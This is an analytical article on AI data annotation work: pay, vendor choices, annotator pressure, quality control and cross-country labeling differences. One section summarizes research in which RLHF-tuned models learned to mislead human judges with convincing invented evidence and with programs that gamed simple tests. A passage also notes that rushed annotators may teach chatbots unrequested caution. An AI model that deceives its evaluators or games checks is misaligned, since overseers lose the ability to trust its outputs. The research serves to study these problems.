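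Price may have played a part in one departure, in the United States. According to Silva, Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, a year after the US annotators training what is now Gemini won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said that it wanted to be more efficient and would give the work to new suppliers. The timing suggests that the raise may have been the reason, but one can't tell without knowing who the new suppliers were and what they charged.

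Google dropped another vendor, Scale AI, the following year, after Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of the company. Google reportedly wanted to keep a competitor from learning about its plans, and wages were not a factor. Google had supplied about a fifth of Scale's income.

A developer that changes vendors gets a new annotator pool, whether it changes over a scandal, over a trade secret, or to save money, so its motive makes no difference to the resulting model. But clients' departures from vendors are poor evidence that price determines the model's values, because that claim depends on why they left.

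### Experts and speakers of particular languages

Developers have started to pay some annotators very well. In November 2026, Outlier, the other Scale AI platform, advertised up to $180 an hour for physicians in the United States, up to $12.50 for Swahili work in Tanzania, and up to $7.50 for Tagalog work in the Philippines. Julian Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed platform workers for six years, published the figures in an essay that Infobae summarizes.

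Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, wrongly presents the 24 to 1 pay ratio as different pay for the same work. A cardiologist on Outlier invents complicated heart cases, checks reports written by AI and ranks the system's answers. Neither she nor a Tagalog speaker in the Philippines could do the other's job. The ratio combines differences in profession, language and country, so nobody can tell from it how much is due to country alone.

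The two language jobs make a better comparison, though still a rough one. The Swahili job pays two thirds more than the Philippine one, although Tanzania is poorer and the rate should be lower if Outlier simply followed local wages. Perhaps the platform has trouble finding enough suitable Swahili speakers, whereas the Philippines has a large outsourcing industry to recruit from. Such a shortage can raise pay even where local wages are low.

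Language can also tie a task to one country. Dias found Brazilians checking posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen, on subjects such as politics and the floods in Brazil. They received about 10 US cents a post and had to get through 40 posts an hour. The pay was low, but Meta could not have sent this work to Nairobi, since it needed people who read Portuguese and followed Brazilian news. (Some of the annotators, short of time and guidance, asked ChatGPT how to classify the posts, in which case neither their country nor their wages explains the label.)

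Expertise is scarce at the top of the market. Dagens PS's Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes pay at Mercor, an American company that supplies professionals to AI developers. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, while simple annotation tasks pay $12 to $25. Its chief executive says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* cites an offer of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and reports that experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform.

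At Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, experts would earn about $925,000 for the 100,000 comparisons, nearly seven times the US wage bill in the table. A developer who spends that much is paying for knowledge that ordinary annotators lack, such as how to tell whether a cardiac report is right.

Selecting annotators by credentials also narrows the pool. Mercor claims to accept 1 to 2 percent of applicants, and according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, applicants must first pass a video interview with an AI avatar that assesses how they speak as well as what they know. Much, but not all, expert work has a right answer. When two replies to a frightened patient are both medically correct, a physician who prefers the blunter one makes the same kind of choice as the annotator in the marriage example. Her preferences may be typical of American doctors but unusual among patients.

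All these rates are advertised ones, and most are maximums. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report on a company that promised €26 an hour or more for annotation in Swedish, while workers described earning as little as €3. According to Posada's essay, a designer was labeling videos for Meta at $21 an hour when the project ended, and it returned a few days later under another name at $16. CWA, an American union, argues from the testimony of US annotators that low pay isn't confined to poor countries.

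### What companies keep to themselves

Silva's map of 30 vendors is the broadest attempt to identify their clients. She linked 18 to Amazon and 15 each to Google and Microsoft. Twenty have their headquarters in the United States, but many recruit worldwide, so a vendor's headquarters is a poor guide to where its annotators are. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used for their models. OpenAI does not name its vendors either.

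Annotators often can't say who their work is for. Dias found projects that carried only a nickname and a short description, and workers commonly sign agreements not to discuss their projects. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* mentions an investigation in which Kenyans labeling data for Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned the platform or who Scale's clients were.

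How developers choose between vendors is also largely hidden. Amazon's cloud business recommends several annotation vendors to its customers, and its promotional material mentions checks on cybersecurity and confidentiality agreements. Silva found no sign that Amazon checks pay or working conditions. A customer who picks from such a list may never learn where the annotators live. Price could then affect the annotator pool even though nobody at the developer chose a country.

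To test whether price shaped a particular chatbot, a researcher would want to know which countries its preference labels came from, how many came from each, what the developer paid, and which other vendors it turned down. Each public case lacks something essential. Sama's price and low-wage location are known, but its labels were used to train a filter rather than a chatbot. The InstructGPT survey covers people who compared chatbot answers, many of them from poorer countries, but it reports their nationalities and not their wages. Anthropic described the location and pay of most of its early annotators, but they were Americans earning more than the minimum wage.

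## What annotators say about pay, deadlines and guessing the client's answer

Contracts and wage figures don't reveal how an annotator decides which of two answers to mark as better, but researchers and journalists have asked annotators in Venezuela, Kenya, the United States and elsewhere about their work. The annotators' accounts complicate the worry about cheap labor. An annotator who can't afford to lose the work has good reason to give the answer the client will accept, whatever she thinks of it. If a Kenyan annotator does this perfectly, she produces the same label as an equally compliant American, and the chatbot learns nothing about Kenya from her.

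### Labeling against one's own judgment

In *The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America*, Posada (2021) concluded that platforms compel annotators to sort data according to the client's ideological preferences, even when those conflict with the annotators' own worldview. The conclusion draws on interviews with Venezuelan annotators on four major platforms and on the platforms' own documents. Posada also analyzed web traffic for 93 platforms and found that demand for annotation came mainly from rich countries and the labor mainly from poorer ones.

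The two-page published summary doesn't give the number of interviews or an example of a label that someone changed. Many Venezuelan annotators also labeled images for self-driving cars, where ideology hardly comes up.

In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how the client's values enter through the labeling instructions, which annotators can seldom question. Whoever pays for the project therefore decides what the categories mean, a conclusion that Smart and colleagues take from Miceli and colleagues' research at annotation firms in Latin America and elsewhere. Their paper combines other researchers' fieldwork with social theory and includes no interviews of its own. They compare annotation with experimental psychology, which has relied too heavily on subjects from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. In annotation, most of the people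 making the judgments live outside those societies but apply categories that come from them.

Annotators can probably question a category much more often with some clients than with others. The SAM 3 team answered annotators' questions, but the Sama annotator who asked OpenAI about ambiguous consent got no recorded reply.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "performative alignment" to describe annotators suppressing their own view and guessing what the client wants, because a wrong answer may go unpaid. The paper reviews 346 papers that deal substantially with annotation, selected from 30,897 presented at seven computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the 346 concern rich countries. For the claim about guessing, it cites only three studies, all from 2022: Miceli and Posada on data production, Varanasi and colleagues on low-income women doing crowdwork,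 and Wang and colleagues on the aspirations behind annotation.

Some of these works also share authors. Posada wrote the Venezuelan study and coauthored both the review and one of the three studies it cites. Ding Wang coauthored the review, another of the three studies, and *Discipline and Label*. Specialists often review their own field, and this is no reason to doubt what annotators told them. But because the agreement comes from a few connected researchers, it is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent publications would be.

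### How an opinion drops out of the data

Drawing on research into three platforms in Venezuela, Posada (2026) argues in *Platform Extractivism* that the platforms profited from the country's economic instability by targeting vulnerable people.

Outsourcing firms with regular employees can create a similar dependence. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) examines one example, Sama, which presents itself as an ethical employer that lifts disadvantaged people out of poverty. The researchers, based mostly at Oxford and Essex, visited three Sama centers in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023. They interviewed annotators and managers, observed the production floors, read company documents, and later held follow-up interviews online about harassment and discrimination. They found low wages, insecure jobs and tight discipline. Sama made many changes after hearing the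 preliminary findings, so the paper describes the centers as they were that spring.

Muldoon and colleagues say competition causes the pressure that vendors pass on to annotators, since small differences in unit cost can move a contract to the other side of the world. They conclude that AI products made this way are ethically doubtful, which is a separate question from whether better-treated annotators would have chosen different labels.

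WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes research by Ter Hoeven, whose team interviewed 137 data workers in Europe. About 8 percent of data workers there relied on the work as their main income, and these workers suffered most from poor conditions. Others had above-average household incomes and seemed not to need the money.

An example with invented numbers shows why dependence matters. A task pays 20 cents. In the marriage example, an annotator prefers B, the answer about the trusted aunt, but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the client will accept only A and a 30 percent chance that it will accept only B. She can expect to earn 14 cents if she picks A and 6 cents if she picks B. Suppose each rejection also raises her risk of losing her account by one in a thousand, and the account is worth $300 to her. Each rejection then costs her another 30 cents on average. Picking B instead of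 A therefore costs her an average of 20 cents, as much as the task pays, with 8 cents coming from lost pay and 12 cents from the added risk to her account. An annotator who could replace the income immediately would lose only the 8 cents.

She can learn what the client accepts from the instructions, training examples, and her own rejected tasks. After a few hundred tasks, she may choose A without thinking much about the aunt, and her opinion would then be missing from her answer before anyone checks it.

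If an annotator gives her own opinion anyway, it may be discarded in quality control. Vendors and developers often compare annotators' answers and keep the majority's choice. Munir and colleagues object that this treats every disagreement as an error. Common agreement statistics make the problem worse, because a team can improve its score by removing the annotators or labels that diverge. Munir and colleagues cite research in which annotators from a region flagged exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders accepted them as representative. If most annotators are outsiders, a majority vote records the depictions as acceptable. In another study they cite, changing the demographic makeup of a simulated jury altered 14 percent of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

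Munir and colleagues expect majority voting to favor a Western, white and male perspective. That is plausible for a pool made up mostly of such people. In a pool hired entirely in Nairobi, however, a majority vote would preserve the prevailing Kenyan view, and could even strengthen it, while overriding Kenyans who disagree with it. In the earlier example, annotators picked B 59 percent of the time at the new vendor and 49 percent at the old one. If three annotators vote independently on each pair and every pair is equally contested, B wins about 63 percent of the majority votes at the new vendor and 48 percent at the old one, which widens the gap from 10 points to 15.

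Comparing annotators' answers with the client's has the opposite effect, because it penalizes even a view that every annotator in the pool shares. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors this way. Whether quality control removes a country's values or reinforces them therefore depends on whose answers the vendor treats as correct.

The most detailed account of how annotators settle disagreements about chatbot answers comes from the United States. For the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former annotators at the vendor GlobalLogic. One said she was given two answers to a prompt, chose the one that fit the guidelines better, and rated it for violations. Other annotators judged the same case, and if their ratings differed, they held a "consensus meeting" to resolve the difference.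 In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

The sociologist Antonio Casilli told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway such a group. But discussion can also improve a label. Munir and colleagues cite research on hate speech from conflict zones, where disagreement among annotators reached 71 percent and deliberation among local experts brought out context that a single label couldn't capture. The effect of discussion probably depends largely on whether an annotator in the minority can keep disagreeing without risking her job.

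The finished dataset contains one label and usually no record of any argument over it. Munir and colleagues report that the small decisions annotators make about difficult cases are rarely documented. A developer who sees two annotators agree can't tell whether they agreed from the start, guessed the same client preference, or agreed only after one gave in at a meeting, and so may take high agreement as proof that the question was easy.

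### Whose values remain

If annotators guess the client's answer well, precarity makes their labels reflect the client's values instead of their own. This may be the opposite of the usual worry about cheap labor, which is that the annotators' values end up in the chatbot. It also differs from the annotator-state hypothesis, in which distress adds a preference for validating answers. Both effects could happen, perhaps on different kinds of questions.

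The best example of instructions overriding annotators' own judgment comes from GlobalLogic, which sent its annotators new guidelines in April 2025. Under the guidelines, which Bansal has seen, an answer that repeated a user's hate speech, harassment or sexually explicit material no longer counted as a safety violation, as long as the model hadn't produced the material itself. Rachael Sawyer, an annotator from Texas, said the model previously could not use racial slurs at all. Annotators now had to judge such answers differently, even if their own opinion of slurs had not changed.

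Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception to its published rules for cases where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Whatever the reason for the new guidelines, annotators could follow the rule in them without agreeing with it. The example is less useful for understanding the marriage question, where two answers may both satisfy the instructions and the annotator has to guess which one the client wants.

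Guessing would shrink the difference between two pools of annotators only if they guess alike. Suppose that half of each vendor's labels are guesses about what the client wants, and that annotators at both vendors guess B 20 percent of the time. B's share falls from 49 to 34.5 percent at the old vendor and from 59 to 39.5 percent at the new one, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. But annotators in another country who have never met the client have to rely on their idea of what an American company wants. If those at the new vendor guess B 40 percent of the time, B's share there is 49.5 percent, and the gap widens to 15 points. The labels would then differ by country because of what people in each country believe about the client.

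Working conditions, rather than the client's or the annotator's values, sometimes explain the choice. According to Munir and colleagues, the pay system rewards quick, generic answers that ignore context. An annotator who doesn't know what the client wants might pick the answer that sounds safer, and the chatbot would learn a caution that nobody specifically asked for. Munir and colleagues also report that annotators tend to confirm a machine's plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. When a person only checks labels proposed by a model, the model's preferences are likely to remain in the labels.

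An annotator's job can also be to play someone else. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography and then worked a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots. Software assigned him personas, and he wrote as a woman to men and as a man to women. He suspected that the people he wrote to were in the United States. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, points out that companies can use such conversations to train the systems that the workers impersonate. If a company trained a model on Asia's messages, the model would learn from his impersonations of other people, which might still be distinctively Kenyan but would be a poor guide to his own values.

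### Deadlines and insecurity in the United States

Annotators in rich countries describe many of the same pressures. The union CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and earned a median of $15 an hour. That is far above Kenyan wages, but 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent of respondents said they were paid for that time.

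More than half of the annotators whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt it was often too short for accurate work. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Some interviewees were also frustrated that they couldn't give detailed feedback that might have improved the model.

The survey probably overstates how common these problems are, because AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which are more likely to reach people with complaints. The report concludes that US conditions resemble those in poorer countries, but the survey covered only Americans, so the comparison depends on other people's research abroad. The survey is better evidence that such conditions exist in the United States than of how they compare with conditions in Nairobi.

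One GlobalLogic annotator says she had 30 minutes per task when she started, but only 15 about six months later. In those 15 minutes she had to read, check and rate answers of around 500 words each. With two answers per task, reading alone would take about four minutes at an ordinary pace, leaving eleven to check the facts and decide on ratings. She came to doubt the quality of her ratings.

Another annotator, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was told at first to put quality before speed. Within days her team leaders were asking why she was taking so long, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. A Google rule change in December 2024 had stopped Gemini annotators from skipping prompts outside their expertise. Google told them to rate the parts they understood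 and add a note about the rest.

These annotators also had reason to fear for their jobs. GlobalLogic's team of more specialized annotators had grown to almost 2,000, but rolling layoffs from the start of 2025 cut its whole annotation workforce to roughly 1,500. Contractors at other vendors also worked under pressure. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarizes an earlier Bloomberg investigation, in which contractors at Appen and Accenture described reviewing answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, at great speed for as little as $14 an hour.

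Most of GlobalLogic's specialized annotators lived in the United States and rated answers in English. They were presumably culturally close to American users, yet they reported deadlines, insecurity and colleagues who bullied them into agreement. A developer that moved its annotation from Nairobi to Texas would change the annotators' backgrounds but might get just as much guessing. The pressure may be stronger in Nairobi, where losing the job could leave an annotator with fewer alternatives. But alternatives vary within a country too. In the US survey, 45 percent of respondents had no job apart from data work.

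Google, however, told Bansal that such ratings are one of many combined measurements of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, the GlobalLogic accounts describe annotators grading a model rather than training it, and the grades could matter only by influencing which version Google releases.

### Counting the changed labels

Interviews can't show how many labels guessing changed. An annotator may remember choosing the answer she thought the client wanted, but no dataset records the answer she would otherwise have chosen. Even frequent guessing may change few labels. If she correctly guesses the client's answer on every task, but would have chosen it anyway on 95 percent of them, guessing changes only 5 percent of her labels. The share might be close to zero on factual questions and much higher on questions about marriage or religion.

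The direction of the changes is just as hard to establish. Sawyer's account suggests that GlobalLogic's new guidelines made labels more permissive, since they allowed material that annotators had previously rejected. An annotator more permissive than her client would have to label more strictly. Researchers need the questions and answers to work out which happens more often, but annotators' confidentiality agreements usually cover them. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan organization that is campaigning against the strictest of those agreements.

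People who agree with their client also have less to tell an interviewer. An annotator who finds the instructions sensible may never notice that she is following them, while one who had to approve a racial slur will remember it. Researchers can therefore learn how pressure works from interviews, but interviews are a poor way to estimate how common it is.

A researcher could estimate how much guessing affects labels by asking the same annotators to label the same contested pairs twice. They would work once under normal conditions, with their pay and account at risk, and once anonymously, for guaranteed pay, giving their own opinion. Half the annotators would do the anonymous round first, and enough time would pass between rounds for everyone to forget their earlier choices. The number of changed labels would give the estimate. Running the test with both a Kenyan and an American pool would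 show whether guessing makes the two pools' labels more alike. Even then, some annotators might treat the researcher as another client and guess what she hoped to find.

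## Experiments on pay, time limits and money worries

Guaranteeing annotators' pay so that they feel free to give their own opinions would probably also change how carefully they work. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, offered 1,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk 50 cents to look for 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. When no bonus was offered, workers who were told they would be paid if they found just one mistake found 1.5 fewer on average than workers given no such guarantee. Workers without the guarantee apparently tried harder because they thought the client might reject poor work. So if an annotator's label changes once her pay is guaranteed, she may be giving her real opinion or may have read the answers less carefully.

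A careless annotator's errors mostly average out. An annotator in a hurry may instead favor longer or more confident answers, because length and tone take only seconds to judge. These errors are consistent, so the model learns to write long, confident answers. Neither annotator's values have changed. They would change only if the pressure altered what she considers good advice, which is the hypothesis about annotators under strain. Most experiments on pay use tasks with a right answer, so researchers can easily measure carelessness but can't detect a change of values.

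### What higher pay buys

According to Ho and colleagues, earlier experiments had mostly found that higher pay led crowdworkers to complete more tasks but not to do them better. In the spelling experiment, however, workers who received $1.50 instead of 50 cents found on average 1.3 more of the 20 mistakes. A $1 bonus for finding at least three quarters of the mistakes that other workers had found worked equally well and cost less, about 97 cents per worker in total, because not everyone earned it.

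Ho and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier research partly to uncertainty. Their workers didn't know how much they had to do to be sure of their money, so a larger payment gave them more to lose. In a second experiment, workers looked for mistakes in an article that contained 20. Those who could earn the bonus by finding five found about two fewer than those who had to find a quarter of the mistakes others had found, although the two targets were nearly the same.

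The bonus did not help with every task:

| Task | Workers | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of a $1 bonus for good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found out of 20 |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | More correct answers than under any other pay scheme tested |
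| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No | No clear effect; workers without a bonus already got 95% right |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | No clear effect; workers without a bonus got 75% right |

Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus helps only where extra effort can improve the result. Extra effort can improve some preference labels but not others. An annotator with time to look up a drug dose will catch an error that a rushed colleague misses, but more time won't reveal whether a daughter should put her own wishes first. Better pay should therefore make labels more accurate on questions of fact without pushing them in any particular direction on questions of value.

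That changes if the pay depends on the answer. Before anyone can pay a bonus for good work on a contested question, somebody has to decide what counts as good work. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of fourteen incentive schemes, four of which tied pay to performance. Of those four, only the scheme that penalized workers for disagreeing with other workers made a significant difference, even though the sums were about 3 cents on a 30-cent task. On a question about marriage, the same penalty would give an annotator a reason to predict her colleagues' answers, much as the fear of having her work rejected gives her a reason to predict the client's.

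Later results are mixed. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 Americans check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, by ranking among the most accurate tenth. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may already have been doing their best at a difficult task. Beck and colleagues also cite two studies in which higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels.

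*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) is more favorable to higher pay, concluding that clear rules and higher pay both improve performance. In its experiment, 307 people labeled images for £4.50. The wording of their instructions varied, and some could earn another £3 for accuracy.

A change in pay may affect work more than the level of pay does. In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus by itself affected neither quality nor effort. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. A platform that cuts its rates could therefore get worse work than one that had always paid the lower rate. The designer whose project for Meta came back at a lower rate faced roughly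 this kind of cut.

Researchers also tend to pay far more than the vendors in Nairobi. The crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted labeling of subjective material, lived in the United States or Britain and had at least some college education. They received $12 an hour, six times the highest take-home pay that Perrigo found on OpenAI's project at Sama, and the researchers raised the payment if the task took longer than planned. Experiments like these compare decent pay with slightly better pay, so they are a poor guide to what happens at $1.50 an hour, when workers who lose their account might be unable to pay rent.

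### Money worries at work

Low pay could also affect judgments indirectly, if annotators are thinking about debts while they work. Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, tested this with 408 low-income men in rural Odisha, India. For two weeks, in a season with little farm work, the men stitched leaves into disposable plates for restaurants at a piece rate. Most would have struggled to find 1,000 rupees, about four days' wages, in an emergency.

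All the men earned money under the same rules, but some received all of it at the end, while others were paid four days before the end for the work they had done so far. Those who received money early immediately paid off loans and bought food, clothing and fuel. Starting the next day, they produced 6.9 percent more plates than the others.

The plates also showed how attentive the men had been, since a distracted worker uses extra leaves and makes holes by pulling out wrong stitches. Early pay reduced such lapses by 0.08 standard deviations, though this could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.09). Among the poorer men, the reduction was 0.13 standard deviations, and the evidence was stronger (p = 0.04). When Kaur and colleagues raised the piece rate instead, the men produced more, apparently by working faster, but their lapses did not change.

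This is strong evidence that financial strain can affect work, but the work was making leaf plates by hand, which doesn't involve giving opinions. The effect also may not carry over to annotators in richer countries. Kaur and colleagues mention an American study that tested low-income people in the days before and after payday and found no difference in how well they thought or made decisions.

If money worries do make annotators more careless, their labels could shift consistently in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that erratic annotators rated prompts as less harmful, so financial strain could make a pool of annotators look more permissive even if nobody in it had become more tolerant. A developer who saw only the labels might attribute the difference to the annotators' culture.

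### Speed, fatigue and surface cues

Many annotators report that their deadlines have become too short. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) found no pattern of quick labels being worse. Three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, which is spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana. They did a training round and then seven batches, and the typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9.

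Agreement between the students also fell, from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But it held steady between the first two batches, when the students sped up most, and dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth, when their pace had largely leveled off.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when they all labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines made the students spread their work over more days. Fatigue could also be responsible, because the longest delays came in the later batches, when two of the students were increasingly giving the same label several times in a row. The students couldn't see each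 other's labels, but they may have been sitting together when they labeled a tweet within the same minute.

The study measured agreement, not accuracy. Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", but the published counts don't show whether tired students drifted towards one of the two, which would matter for a model. The students also set their own pace, and getting faster through practice may not harm judgment the way racing a timer might.

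Research on imposed time limits is less reassuring. James (2026) summarizes several studies in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of ways to measure agreement. Tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, limits on viewing time reduce performance, and long sessions without breaks make people's answers more variable. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied more on an AI system's suggestion when they had less time to decide. James adds that deadlines may raise agreement for the wrong reasons, which could happen if hurried annotators all use the same shortcut.

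In the marriage example, such a shortcut could look like a difference in values. The old vendor's annotators pick B, the answer about the trusted aunt, 49 percent of the time. Suppose the developer halves the time per task, and on a fifth of the pairs annotators can no longer read both answers, so they pick the longer one. B is always longer, because explaining how to involve an aunt takes more words than advising the user to speak plainly. B's share rises to 0.8 × 49 + 0.2 × 100 ≈ 59 percent, the same share it got from the new vendor's annotators because more of them favored mediation.

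The developer could separate the two explanations by writing a short version of B and a long version of A. B would still win about 59 percent of the time at the new vendor, but would drop to 39 percent among the hurried annotators. Without such pairs, the developer can't tell from the labels whether annotators liked the aunt or the length, and a chatbot trained on those labels might give more of both.

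### From a shortcut to a model's habit

The closest anyone has come to following an evaluator's shortcut into a trained model may be the work of Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to tune one model that answered questions about long passages and another that wrote programs. People then judged answers from before and after tuning, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Tuning barely made the models more correct, but it made their mistakes more convincing:

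| Task | Source of the reward in training | Wrong answers accepted before tuning | Wrong answers accepted after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgments from people with no time limit | 41% | 65% |
| Questions | Preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The time limits applied to the people who judged the models, not to those whose labels trained them. The labels behind the first row came from people who had no time limit, and the increase was about the same as with the Chatbot Arena labels. Removing deadlines from the training labels would therefore not have prevented the problem.

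The three-minute limit probably made the judges easier to mislead. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. But Wen and colleagues had no group of judges with unlimited time, so the size of the effect is unknown. Low pay is unlikely to explain why the judges were misled. The judges of the questions were experienced readers who earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one, or between $30 and $60 an hour if they used the full three minutes.

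The programming experiment is better evidence about shortcuts. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that people checked a program by running two or three simple tests. They built this habit into the reward, which the model earned by passing the two simplest tests available. After tuning, the model wrote incorrect programs that passed the judges' own tests. The programs were also harder to read, so the judges relied even more on testing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, tuning misled the judges far less often.

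The tuned question-answering model produced more convincing invented evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Wen and colleagues cite other research in which people approved flawed answers that were long or assertive, and a case in which a model trained on readers' upvotes learned to write longer, worse answers. These findings concern accuracy and style. They make it plausible that surface cues influence a finished model, but they don't show that pressure on annotators changes the model's position on marriage or religion. Wen and colleagues' two models were small even for 2024, and developers increasingly train programming models on automatic checks, which leaves less room for this shortcut.

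A direct test would randomly assign annotators to different pay or deadlines, have them compare the same pairs of answers, and train a separate model on each group's labels. Neither James's summary nor Beck and colleagues' review of incentives mentions such an experiment, and there may not be one.

The labels for such an experiment would be fairly cheap. A developer would need about 4,400 independent labels from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference in how often the groups choose B. If each annotator supplies 100 labels, and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.01, Kish's formula raises the number to about 8,700 labels from 87 people per group. An American annotator working for $16 an hour costs $1.33 per comparison, so wages for both groups would total about $23,000, a small fraction of the contract that Lambert describes.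 Training the models would cost extra, but a developer could first check whether the two groups' labels differed.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator who is short of time can also ask a chatbot which label to give, as some of the Brazilians interviewed by Dias did. The label then records the chatbot's judgment and reflects little of the annotator's values. The interviews show that this happens, but not how common it is among people who compare chatbot answers.

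Beck and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well people check a machine's suggestions when they look at them. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82 percent of the wrong digits but only 31 percent of the errors that took an understanding of the labeling rules to spot. Those with a favorable view of AI missed more errors than skeptics did. When participants had to type in the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, whether right or wrong.

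The right answers to these questions were printed in a table on the same screen. An annotator who asks a chatbot to choose between two acceptable answers about marriage has nothing to check its choice against, so she may be even more likely to accept it. Her mistakes would also be less random. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people who correct machine-made labels make more systematic errors than people who label from scratch.

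Annotators who use the same chatbot would also give more similar labels. If the old and new vendors' annotators both took 30 percent of their labels from one chatbot, the 10-point gap between the two pools would shrink to 7, whatever labels the chatbot gave. A comparison of annotators in two countries could then understate how much people's judgments differ between those countries, though it would still accurately describe the labels a developer gets.

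## Do annotators in different countries label the same item differently?

The formal argument used a hypothetical 20-point difference between two groups of annotators on a question about marriage. Researchers can measure real differences by giving people in several countries the same items to label. Most have used offensive comments, hate speech or unsafe chatbot replies, which need only simple labels and reliably divide opinion. They find that labels differ on average between countries, but differ far more between individuals within a country.

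### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these studies, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments, and grouped the countries into eight regions. Ghana and Nigeria, for instance, represent sub-Saharan Africa. The study included India but not Kenya, the Philippines or Venezuela, three of the countries best known for cheap annotation.

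The participants came from an online survey panel and had to describe their English as very good. Each rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Five of the 40 were harmless test comments, such as "Ditto to everything said here", and the study excluded anyone who took offense at one of them. The rest came from a set of 4,554 comments that Jigsaw, a Google company, had published for training filters. Jigsaw's annotators had disagreed about half of them, and another 40 percent mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. The results therefore describe contentious comments and provide little evidence about ordinary text.

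Davani and colleagues found that annotators' ratings of offensiveness differed by region. On a scale starting at 0 for "not offensive at all", the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and East Asia (which here includes Vietnam). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. There was no clear difference between North America and Western Europe, or between sub-Saharan Africa and the region that combined India and Singapore. The regional differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or economic status.

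The largest gap, 0.39 points between Oceania and the Arab countries, is about 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve and half of Oceania's annotators rated a comment above some cutoff, about 61 percent of annotators in the Arab countries would too. That difference is close to the invented 10-point gap between the two vendors in the marriage example. The conversion is rough because real ratings bunch up at the harmless end of the scale, and most pairs of regions are closer together than these two.

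One unusual panel can also change a study's overall result. Chinese participants gave an average rating below 0.6, while Egyptians, Brazilians, Indians and Argentines all averaged above 1.2. Two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50, a far larger share than in most countries, so the low ratings may reflect the panel's ages as well as Chinese norms. Participants from countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give lower ratings. This pattern could easily be chance when China is included (p = 0.18), but the evidence for it is much stronger when China is excluded (p = 0.005).
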